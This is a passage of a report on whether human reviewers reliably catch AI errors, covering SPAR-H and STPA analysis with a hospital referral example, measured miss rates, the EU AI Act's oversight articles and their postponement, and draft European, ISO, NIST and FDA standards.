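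Next, the analyst rates eight working conditions, called performance shaping factors, and each rating has a multiplier. The table gives the highest multipliers for diagnosis from the method's 2005 manual, with examples from the hospital.

| Working condition | Highest multiplier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10, or certain failure | The nurse has one minute for a letter that takes one minute to read (10) |
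| Stress | 5 | Nurses who fall behind fear for their jobs |
| Complexity | 5 | The patient has several conditions that affect one another |
| Experience and training | 10 | The nurse started last month |
| Procedures | 50 | Nobody has written down what counts as urgent |
| Equipment and displays | 50 | The screen shows false information |
| Fitness for duty | 5, or certain failure | The nurse is exhausted or overconfident (5) |
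| Work processes | 2 | The day shift doesn't tell the night shift about known faults |

Fitness for duty, which includes boredom, comes closest to automation complacency.

The analyst then multiplies the nominal probability by all the multipliers. Several bad conditions together can push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so SPAR-H has a correction formula:

P = (N × M) / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

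N is the nominal probability and M is the product of the multipliers. In effect, the formula multiplies the odds of failure, rather than the probability, by M, so the resulting probability never reaches 1.

After that, the analyst raises the probability if the failure depends on an earlier one, as it may when two reviewers check the same output. Finally, the analyst checks that the result is not implausibly small. Whaley and colleagues suggest a floor of 1 in 100,000 for a single error. They reason that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour, so nobody can credibly claim that an operator fails less often than that.

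The hospital's result depends heavily on how the analyst rates two of the conditions. These figures cover only the diagnosis, since the action adds very little, and keep the false override rate at 1%:

| Analyst's rating | M | Miss rate | Wrong labels missed | Total errors with nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything nominal | 1 | 1% | 2 | 100 |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10% | 20 | 118 |
| AI's wrong label counts as misleading | 50 | 50% | 100 | 198 |
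| Both | 500 | 83% | 167 | 265 |

Two competent analysts could disagree about whether a wrong label is a misleading display, and their estimated miss rates would then differ by a factor of 50. Whaley and colleagues include faulty indications in that category, which suggests that a wrong label belongs there. But their definition also requires that the necessary information be unavailable from any source, and the nurse has the letter.

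The rule for missing information is more worrying. An analyst who doesn't know enough to rate a condition must mark it "insufficient information", which has the same multiplier as nominal. A hospital that has never studied its reviewers would get a miss rate of about 1% by default. This rule may be acceptable for nuclear plants, which train their crews in simulators and investigate every incident. In AI review, it gives an organization that hasn't studied its reviewers a lower error estimate than one that has studied them and found poor conditions.

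Analysts also have some choice about when to apply the correction formula. Whaley and colleagues apply it when the result would otherwise exceed 1, whereas the 2005 manual applies it whenever three or more conditions are bad. If the multipliers for extreme stress, high complexity and poor work processes have a product of 50, the miss rate is 50% under Whaley and colleagues' rule and 34% under the manual's.

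### Nominal rates and measured ones

Measured miss rates in AI review are far above 1%. They were about 40% in Yan's experiment, 61% for silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* and 86% in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. Whaley and colleagues expect operators responding to an accident to have error probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.1, so all three results are above the method's normal range.

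Both kinds of figure give the chance that a person fails once something has already gone wrong, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in what they measure. A likelier reason is that a reactor fault usually sets off alarms, and a trained crew with a written procedure knows it must respond, while a wrong label looks the same as the many correct ones before it.

Low stakes may have inflated the measured rates, but a quarter of each would still be roughly 10 to 20 times SPAR-H's nominal rate.

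Some published figures look closer to SPAR-H's but measure something else. Clinicians abandoned a correct answer after using a decision aid in 6% to 11% of consultations, but this is not a miss rate, because the denominator includes consultations in which the advice was right. In an experiment Stein describes, manipulated computer readings of heart traces lowered junior doctors' accuracy from 57% to 48%. The drop was only 9 points, but the doctors were wrong 52% of the time when they had the false readings, and that total error rate is what matters to patients.

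### Does the method suit systems with AI?

In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) doubt that the traditional methods of human reliability analysis can be applied unchanged to systems containing AI. These doubts come from within the field, since Ronald Boring also worked on the SPAR-H guidance.

Part of the problem is technical. The methods offer fixed lists of tasks and working conditions that don't include AI. Analysts are also unlikely to fully understand how a system with millions or billions of parameters will affect the people who use it. If the system keeps learning, any analysis of it soon goes out of date.

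Skogstad and colleagues are more concerned about what AI does to the operator's job. As the system improves, operators rely on it more and understand it less, until they are no longer really in control, although they are still formally in charge. They react more slowly and become less likely to intervene. A single error probability cannot describe this gradual change. Automation can also add work at the worst moment. Skogstad and colleagues cite the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger, who wrote that a last-minute change of runway now means resetting several systems, when a skilled pilot could simply have flown the new approach.

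They also suggest that AI may affect reliability indirectly, by changing how many people an organisation employs, what training they need and how much status the job carries. These effects may not appear on an analyst's worksheet.

Skogstad and colleagues suggest that an analyst can count AI under equipment and displays, complexity or training, because those categories already cover software. The multipliers would still be guesses, since nobody set them with AI in mind. They would prefer new categories made for AI, or methods that simulate how a situation develops over time. They also warn that analysts will tend to be too optimistic about operators who almost never act but are supposed to take over.

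Bye is less worried. Most modern methods start from what the human has to do, and a person who monitors an automated system has much the same job whether or not the automation contains AI. On this view, AI may bring no new kinds of human failure. This is persuasive as a claim about kinds of failure, because people approved wrong outputs before AI. It doesn't help estimate how often they will do so, and Bye, much like Skogstad and colleagues, asks whether an operator who has only monitored for years can still intervene. Bye suggests, as an admittedly wild idea, that a system could deliberately mix bad advice with good to keep its operators alert. An assessor could also use the bad advice to measure how often operators miss errors, provided that nobody acts on it.

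Newer methods divide the operator's work more finely. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA, which Hildebrandt and Arigi asked Claude to apply, separates detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. This suits AI review better than SPAR-H's two categories because it distinguishes a nurse who never opens the letter from one who misjudges it. *Report 5*, an online summary of how three such methods handle AI in nuclear plants, describes IDHEAS-ECA as the easiest to extend because it already models teamwork. It adds that SPAR-H could take extra multipliers for the AI's reliability and the operator's trust, but that its treatment of dependence would need restructuring to handle an earlier action, the AI's advice and the operator's response together.

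A more radical proposal is to simulate the whole team. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard methods model one operator with fixed multipliers, while serious accidents develop through how crews talk and defer to one another. The study simulated the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, with language models playing three crew members in each. The simulated Three Mile Island crew held on to its mistaken diagnosis for 134.8 minutes, compared with about 138 minutes for the real crew.

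The match does not show that the simulations can predict an unknown outcome, because they were steered towards a known one. The instructions for each role already described how that person tended to behave under stress, and a hidden moderator corrected the simulated crew members whenever they strayed from what was historically plausible. Even with this help, the simulations passed only 43.5% of the checks against the record for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl, so the hospital would learn more by planting a few dozen errors.

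### Looking for unsafe control with STPA

An event tree contains only the failures its makers thought to include. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a way to look for failures they missed, but it assigns no probabilities. In *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023) explain that STPA's underlying approach treats a workplace as a system of control and feedback between people, organisations and machines.

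The analyst first names the loss to prevent, in this case harm to a patient who waits too long. The next step is a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. The nurse controls the labels, and the feedback is whatever the screen and the letter show. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe:

- The nurse doesn't change a routine label on an urgent letter.
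- The nurse changes a correct urgent label to routine.
- The nurse corrects the label, but only after the week's urgent appointments have gone.
- The nurse switches the AI off after a fault and switches it back on before anyone has repaired it.

The event tree covered the first two. It had no branch for a correction that comes too late, so it would have counted a late correction as a success.

For each unsafe action, the analyst looks for a belief that would make it seem reasonable. The nurse may leave the routine label alone, thinking that the software has read the attached test results, when it reads only the letter. The screen looks the same either way, so nothing corrects the belief. An analyst using SPAR-H would record this as one more missed error, perhaps with a bad rating for the display. STPA leads to a specific repair, which is to list on the screen the documents the software has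 read.

Managers belong in the diagram as well. A manager may set a target of 60 letters an hour, believing that AI has made the letters quick to check, and may never receive a figure for missed errors that would show otherwise. Joe and colleagues found something similar when they used a related method for analysing past incidents to study the accidental start of an emergency diesel generator at a nuclear plant. People felt pressed by the schedule, and the pressure exposed weak coordination between departments. This was one incident and involved no AI, but an analysis that looked only at the person who started the generator would have missed the schedule pressure and weak coordination.

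Because STPA leaves out probabilities, it cannot show whether the nurse does more good than harm, or which of 40 unsafe actions deserves attention first. It works best before the event tree is built, to identify branches whose probabilities the assessor can then try to measure.

### When a reviewer counts as a safeguard

Gaube and colleagues give a reasonable basis for deciding whether a human reviewer justifies a lower estimate of residual risk. The errors must be detectable, the reviewer must be able to identify them, and intervening must work. If any of these conditions is not met, the estimate should be the same as it would be without a reviewer.

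Reaction time alone can rule out a reviewer. If a car gives its driver four seconds to take over and only 30% of drivers can do it that fast, the miss rate is at least 70%, however attentive the drivers are. In SPAR-H, failure is likewise certain when a task takes longer than the time available. Assessors should time slower operators as well as the average one, and should do so after a long uneventful stretch.

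Volume has the same effect more slowly. If each referral letter takes two minutes to check, 10,000 letters take 333 hours. A hospital that pays for 100 hours gets 3,000 letters checked. Suppose the nurse misses 20% of the errors in those letters and approves the other 7,000 unread. If the errors are spread evenly, the overall miss rate is 76%, whereas a test in which the nurse had plenty of time would have measured a miss rate of 20%. If the 3,000 letters were chosen well enough to contain 80% of the errors, the overall miss rate would fall to 36%.

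Case difficulty is the condition that assessors can most easily overlook, because people and AI systems often fail on the same cases. Pathologists in the lung trial had an error rate of 16.8% when they worked alone. At that rate, the 120 observations in which the model was wrong would have led to about 20 wrong final diagnoses, but there were 94. A reviewer's general competence is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate, which the assessor has to measure on errors that the AI actually makes.

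The same problem returns whenever the AI improves. Suppose the hospital's 200 wrong labels consist of 100 obvious errors, of which the nurse misses 20%, and 100 subtle ones, all of which the nurse misses. The overall miss rate is the same 60% as before. An update then removes the obvious errors, which halves the AI's error rate. The nurse now misses all the remaining errors and still changes 1% of the correct labels to wrong ones, so there are 199 errors with the nurse and 100 without. An assessor who kept using the old 60% miss rate would predict 159 errors and would not realise that the nurse no longer catches any.

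Some reliability targets are out of reach for any reviewer. Bye contrasts AI engineers, who may be content with 94% correct answers, with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. A reviewer closing that gap alone could miss no more than 1 in 60,000 of the AI's errors. Whaley and colleagues normally expect a trained crew to achieve an error rate no lower than 1 in 10,000.

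In such cases Bye would rather limit the AI's inputs and outputs and base the safety claim on conventional backup systems. The hospital could do something similar by booking an urgent appointment for every patient whose letter mentions sudden loss of vision, regardless of the letter's label. That rule covers only the symptoms someone thought to include, but it doesn't become less reliable over the course of the day.

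## What European law and draft standards require

The EU's AI Act sets no maximum miss rate for human reviewers, so an assessor who measures a nurse's miss rate at 60% has no limit in the Act to compare it with. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can hardly defend that judgement without a measured miss rate.

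High-risk systems are either AI with a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's credit, or AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

### How the AI Act divides the work

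*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and keep updating this assessment after the system is on sale. The provider must remove or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers, the organisations that use the system, information and sometimes training. A human reviewer is one of these controls, so a provider should not rely on one to catch errors that better design could prevent.

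The provider must also consider how much knowledge and training to expect from the deployer, and the setting in which people will probably use the system. A company that knows hospitals are short of nurses should not assume that an expert will spend ten minutes on every letter. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. A provider could argue that its assessment need not cover a hospital's staffing because it does not control it.

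Providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. A provider could set a threshold for the system and its reviewer together, for example that no more than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients ends up with a routine label. Article 9 does not expressly require this, and a provider could easily test only the software.

*Article 14*, in the same Commission edition, covers design for human oversight. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

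*Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 26 does not mention workload, so a reviewer who needs more time would have to argue that it counts as "support".

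The instructions could make that duty more specific. Suppose the provider of the hospital's referral software finds that nurses need two minutes per letter to catch errors reliably, and writes this in the instructions. A hospital that pays for 100 hours to check 10,000 letters allows only 36 seconds for each, so it is not following them. The hospital might reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources when carrying out oversight measures. The text does not clearly settle this dispute. If the provider wrote only that a qualified person should review the output, the dispute would not arise.

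The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

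Article 26 gives suspects weaker protection. When police use such a system to search material after the event, they may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on its output. This would forbid what the detective in the Kentucky lawsuit allegedly did, but it might not stop a detective who glances at the two photographs and accepts the software's match.

### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

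None of these three articles applies yet. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce them.

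Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The amendment did not change the text of Articles 9, 14 and 26 but narrowed where they apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that parts of Articles 9 and 14 need not also apply. AI in machinery moves to the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalents of the Act's design requirements. The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The AI Act will therefore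 not require a factory to assign competent overseers to a machine that is high-risk only under product law, though the factory may still have similar duties under workplace safety law.

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Parliament and Council explain that the exemption for existing systems also covers new units of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy an unchanged recruitment system in 2031, and neither the employer nor the provider would have to meet the oversight rules. Providers have a reason not to redesign a poor interface to reduce automation bias, because a redesign that counted as significant would end the exemption.

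The amendment changed Article 4, on AI literacy. The article has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, including ordinary office assistants. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Parliament and Council explain that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

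Weakening the duty probably reduces safety less than it seems to, since general AI courses have not been shown to make people much better at catching errors. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will still require overseers to have the necessary competence and training. The weaker duty matters more for other systems, where it may be the Act's only requirement about the people who use them.

### The draft standards

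Standards should turn these broad duties into requirements a provider can follow. According to the entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a standard on quality management, products that comply with a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. A provider that follows a cited standard on human oversight will therefore have a strong defence, even if the standard requires little.

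CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, released their draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, for public comment in May 2026. Its definition of foreseeable misuse covers the behaviour of every relevant type of user. The draft sets out a process of identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating risks, controlling them, and judging the residual risk for each hazard and overall. This process continues after the system goes on sale.

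The draft defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that specified requirements have been met. The evidence can come from observation, measurement or a test. This definition would help an assessor who doubts that reviewers catch errors, because a provider could not verify a 90% catch rate by citing the reviewers' job titles. The draft also notes that tests in real-world conditions can include usability studies, so a provider could test the people and the software together.

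A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, deals with human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, publishes its table of contents for free and charges at least 105.20 euros for the full text. The contents page of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings on:

- reaction timeframe, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible
- overload and conflict
- limitations on residual risk, among the clauses on measures that deployers carry out
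- awareness of automation bias
- testing for automation bias
- the independence of people who review biometric matches.

These headings closely match the weaknesses that experiments have found in human oversight. The separate heading on testing is the most promising, because Article 14 mentions only awareness. Readers cannot tell from the headings whether a clause is mandatory, what a test must measure or what result is good enough. DIN's project page describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may be less useful to a hospital that only uses one.

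DIN accepted comments on the oversight draft until 7 October 2026. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explains that anyone with an interest in a draft can comment through a member country's standards body without belonging to it. The drafters then meet to resolve the comments before final validation, so the final standards may differ from both drafts.

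The drafts also need to be made consistent. The risk management draft refers readers to Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework for human oversight, but in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to Part 3.

### Objections to the awareness rule

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. Some useful remedies, such as a lighter workload, do not make anyone more aware of the bias.

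They argue that Article 14 should be read to go further and require providers to take measures that actually make automation bias less likely, because it demands that people can oversee the system "effectively". This is persuasive, since the awareness rule implements the general duty of effective oversight. But a provider could point out that the rule only requires it to enable awareness "as appropriate and proportionate".

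In Skitka's flight experiment, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A duty to warn people about this bias may therefore reduce only commission errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although much of the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Sorting some common causes by who controls them shows how uneven the rules are:

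| Cause | Who mainly controls it | Closest duty in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The interface makes doubtful output look certain | Provider | Design for effective oversight (Article 14) |
| The manual leaves out known faults | Provider | Information for deployers (Articles 9 and 14) |
| The reviewer has too many cases | Deployer | "Necessary support" (Article 26) |
| The reviewer lacks the skill to spot errors | Deployer | Competence and training (Article 26) |
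| Managers discourage overrides | Deployer | "Authority" (Article 26) |

Laux and Ruschemeier would close the gap by interpretation, arguing that if lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, deployers should also have to address the causes they control. Article 26 is worded broadly enough to allow this reading, but a deployer would be taking a risk if it waited for a court to explain what "support" means.

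A breach of the awareness rule would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. A nurse who approves a wrong label may have trusted the software, or may have misread the letter and would have made the same mistake without it. Researchers could recreate the working conditions in an experiment, but this would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or look for suspiciously quick decisions in the system's logs. But deployers can delete those logs after six months unless other rules or the system's purpose require them to be kept longer, so the logs may be gone before a wrongly rejected job applicant complains.

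The court would also need to know what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a provider of recruitment software treats a selection as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair under the provider's rule. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably see no discrimination in such a small difference. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds, so if the overseer lets the selection stand, it is unclear whether they have made an error.

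The oversight rules may not apply to some systems for listed uses, because a provider can decide that a system is not high-risk. One possible ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a system decisive even when it is supposed only to support a human decision. They suggest that providers should have to address the bias when they claim the exemption. This would at least make providers explain why they expect the human review to be genuine.

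Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the score was decisive for the later loan decision, even if a person formally had the power to decide.

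### The case for the present wording

Laux and Ruschemeier provide some of the best arguments for the wording they criticise. Researchers do not fully understand what causes automation bias in people who oversee AI, or how it interacts with other biases. The Act also covers very different kinds of work, so a rule that everyone must decide before seeing the AI's answer might help in one workplace and do harm in another.

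A direct duty to reduce automation bias could also backfire, because the simplest way to comply is to make reviewers suspicious of everything. In the hospital example, needless overrides could easily outnumber the AI errors the nurse missed. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that even the present rule may tempt providers to encourage too many overrides, since most of the resulting harm falls on deployers and the people affected. A better rule would require appropriate reliance on the AI.

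Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may also have focused on automation bias to protect human autonomy, accepting that people would sometimes wrongly override the system. That choice is easier to defend for an asylum decision than for a cancer scan, where a patient gains nothing from a doctor's independence if it leads to a missed tumour.

Their own proposal is to leave the detail to standards, which should refer to the state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They proposed this in 2025, partly because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Lawmakers amended it within a year but left Article 14 unchanged. This is weak evidence that lawmakers were satisfied with the article, since the amendment's purpose was to simplify the rules.

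The draft CEN-CENELEC standard requires providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as consolidated findings and generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. Under that definition, a provider could not plausibly claim ignorance of automation bias but could probably ignore a single new trial of warning lights. The definition is sensible when many of the trials are small, but it becomes a problem if good practice lags years behind the evidence.

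The current wording is defensible if authorities take the word "effectively" seriously and ask for evidence. If they accept a warning in the manual instead, Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism is right.

### Checklists or tests

An auditor can check compliance by reviewing documents or by testing the people who oversee the AI system. Reviewing documents is cheaper, but they can be poor evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for checking the output but not whether that person has the time or skill to do it.

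A longer checklist would help only up to a point. Langer and colleagues note that auditors could always add items, such as particular skills for the overseer or a maximum shift length. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best option available. Small companies might instead avoid AI because they cannot tell what compliance requires.

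Langer and colleagues favour testing the overseers in principle but worry about the resources it requires. An organisation needs people who can design and interpret such studies, may need several studies to get a reliable answer, and cannot assume that the result will hold in another workplace. Someone watching an autonomous vehicle needs sustained attention, while someone reviewing job applications may need training in moral reasoning.

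Such a test need not take much staff time, however. Checking 96 wrong and 96 correct referral letters, at two minutes each, would take 6.4 hours, which several nurses could share. This would estimate the miss rate to within about 10 percentage points if their judgements were independent. Expert help would add to the cost, but a provider could design the test once and supply it to every hospital that buys the system. Testing is harder for a system whose errors take days to establish or whose correct output is disputed.

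Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running a test when a checklist is inconclusive. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, so it would be safer to base the decision to test on how much harm a missed error could do. The checklist could then include the measured miss rate and false override rate, the workload during the test and the software version. The organisation should set the acceptable rates before it sees the results, so that it can't make excuses for poor ones afterwards.

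### Spain's "forced error" mode

In a non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Deployers would use it before the system goes live and later for training, to see whether their staff trust the system too much. In the guide's example of a smart insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

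This divides the work sensibly, because the provider knows how the system fails and the deployer has the staff who need testing. AESIA also advises organisations to assess what people have learned from training, pay special attention to new versions of the system, and record both what the system proposed and what the person finally did.

AESIA does not specify how many errors to use or what score counts as a pass, and its examples do not test whether people wrongly reject good output. The guide restricts the forced-error mode to test environments because a forced error in real use could cause a real one. This restriction is clearly right for an insulin pump, but doctors may then know they are being tested and check more carefully than usual. A hospital could get a better idea of everyday performance by mixing planted errors into a long session of simulated routine work.

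Other parts of the guide fit the evidence less well. It presents automation bias largely as a reason to remind people that they have final responsibility, although such reminders had no significant effect on checking in Kupfer and others' experiment. AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when the system takes many actions. An organisation that follows this advice without enough reviewers will record a human approval for every case, even those nobody had time to read.

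## What international, American and sector standards require

The general AI standards from NIST and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC call for organisations to plan and document human oversight, but mostly let them decide how to check that it works. A hospital could follow all of these standards without learning that a nurse checking the AI's labels approves 60% of the wrong ones. The rules for medical devices, nuclear plants and aircraft require more evidence about users, but regulators wrote them for equipment with a fixed purpose, and they don't always require testing users with wrong output.

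### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST (2023) wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for any organisation that develops or uses AI. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary and non-binding, although a customer could require it in a contract.

The framework consists mainly of outcomes, which are short statements of what an organisation should achieve. Those that concern people include defining who oversees the system, having a process for making operators proficient, and involving several disciplines in decisions about risk. Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents* summarises the outcome on oversight, Map 3.5, as calling for a process that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented.

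"Assessed" can be read in different ways, so two hospitals could both say they had achieved the outcome after very different checks. One might plant 96 wrong labels and count how many its nurses miss, while the other might have a manager read the written procedure and find it complete.

In an appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST explains that it did not go further because much of the subject still needed research. It notes that people interpret AI output differently, and that a person and an AI together can be more biased than either alone, or can perform better. The appendix was a fair account of the evidence in 2023, but it does not include a test that assessors could use.

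NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, a supplement to the framework, lists "human-AI configuration" as one of 12 risks. The term covers automation bias and over-reliance, as well as aversion to algorithms and emotional attachment to a chatbot. Including aversion is sensible, but the category is so broad that an organisation could address it by telling users that the chatbot is not a person. That notice would not help a radiologist who misses a bleed by relying too much on AI.

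NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This may affect the framework's outcome on teams, which mentions demographic diversity as well as disciplines and expertise. The deletions that NIST describes don't concern operator proficiency or oversight. Version 1.0 was still current in May 2026, according to the online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*.

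### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The standard is intended for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services (ISO/IEC, 2023), and they can be certified against it. Like other ISO management standards, it requires them to decide what competence their staff need and to keep evidence that staff have it.

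The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so it provides little information about any one reviewer. An auditor would look for a risk assessment and for signs that the hospital acts on it. If the hospital had accepted training records as sufficient evidence that nurses catch errors, the auditor might find the records in order and the system working as described.

Two companion documents offer guidance and set no requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, adapts ISO's general risk management process to AI and lists the level of automation among possible sources of risk. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, covers impact assessments, which examine how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society, according to ADR Association's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. A hospital using both would probably record that nurses may approve wrong labels and that delayed patients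 may suffer, but it would still have to find out for itself how often this happens.

The most relevant document is ISO/IEC 42105, which deals entirely with human oversight. The November 2025 draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation. Public comments in Germany closed on 16 February 2026, according to the ISO/IEC entry in DIN's catalogue. This document too is guidance, but if the final version explains how to measure a miss rate, an auditor checking a hospital against ISO/IEC 42001 could reasonably ask why the hospital had not measured its own.

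### Tests with users of medical devices

Medical device makers have to watch people use their products. The main international standard for this is IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020. It is formally voluntary, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises it, and makers usually follow it to show that a device is safe to use.

The manufacturer first describes the intended users, their tasks and their workplaces. It then identifies what users could do wrong and what harm would follow, tests early designs on small groups, and finally evaluates the scenarios that could cause harm. In its 2016 human factors guidance, FDA similarly asks for a use-related risk analysis to find the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could seriously harm someone. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users then perform these tasks in realistic conditions. The participants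 should resemble the real users, which rules out the company's own staff.

Fifteen participants are enough to reveal a frequent error. If 15 nurses each saw one wrong label and missed it at the 60% rate, about nine would approve it. But if all 15 caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). Under FDA's approach, the manufacturer has to examine each mistake, explain why it happened and consider whether a better design would prevent it; estimating a rate is not the main aim. This works well for problems that are present from the first use, such as a confusing button, but less well for complacency, which may take months to develop.

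The definitions also leave a gap, because IEC 62366-1 does not count an unexpected result caused by a malfunction as a use error. A manufacturer could argue that a missed bleed is the software's failure, deal with it under the separate standard for device risk, and test users only on whether they can open the scan and read the display. The better reading is that the software's mistake and the radiologist's acceptance of it are different events, and the second is a use error. But user tests will cover that error only if the manufacturer chooses to include wrong output among its test scenarios.

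The standard also excludes "abnormal use", roughly a deliberate violation that the manufacturer could not reasonably prevent through the interface. Knowingly leaving letters unopened might qualify, even if the hospital allows a nurse only 36 seconds per letter and the nurse has no realistic alternative.

### When the ability to check replaces the test

Some medical software is exempt from US device rules because a clinician can check its advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software qualifies. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

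FDA links the last condition to automation bias, which it defines much as researchers do, including errors of both commission and omission. It reasons that urgency makes the bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the condition, no matter how clear its explanations are.

For other software, the evidence is mostly information. FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, such as missing or corrupted data. Makers may need to test usability "in some cases". The guidance is non-binding, so makers can meet the statutory condition in other ways.

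FDA's advice about what to put on the screen is sensible, but following it is weak evidence that doctors catch errors. Doctors may not check a recommendation even when they have the information to do so, and the citations in the dermatology study did harm as well as good. FDA is right that doctors need a way to review recommendations, and a test that includes a few wrong ones would show whether doctors use it.

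The 2026 guidance also moved the discussion of automation bias. Under earlier guidance, FDA considered the level of automation and time pressure when deciding whether software only supported a doctor's decision. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argues that removing these factors from that test widens the range of software that falls outside device regulation. According to the National Law Review, FDA now considers both factors when deciding whether a doctor can independently review the software's advice. The practical effect may therefore be smaller than the removal suggests.

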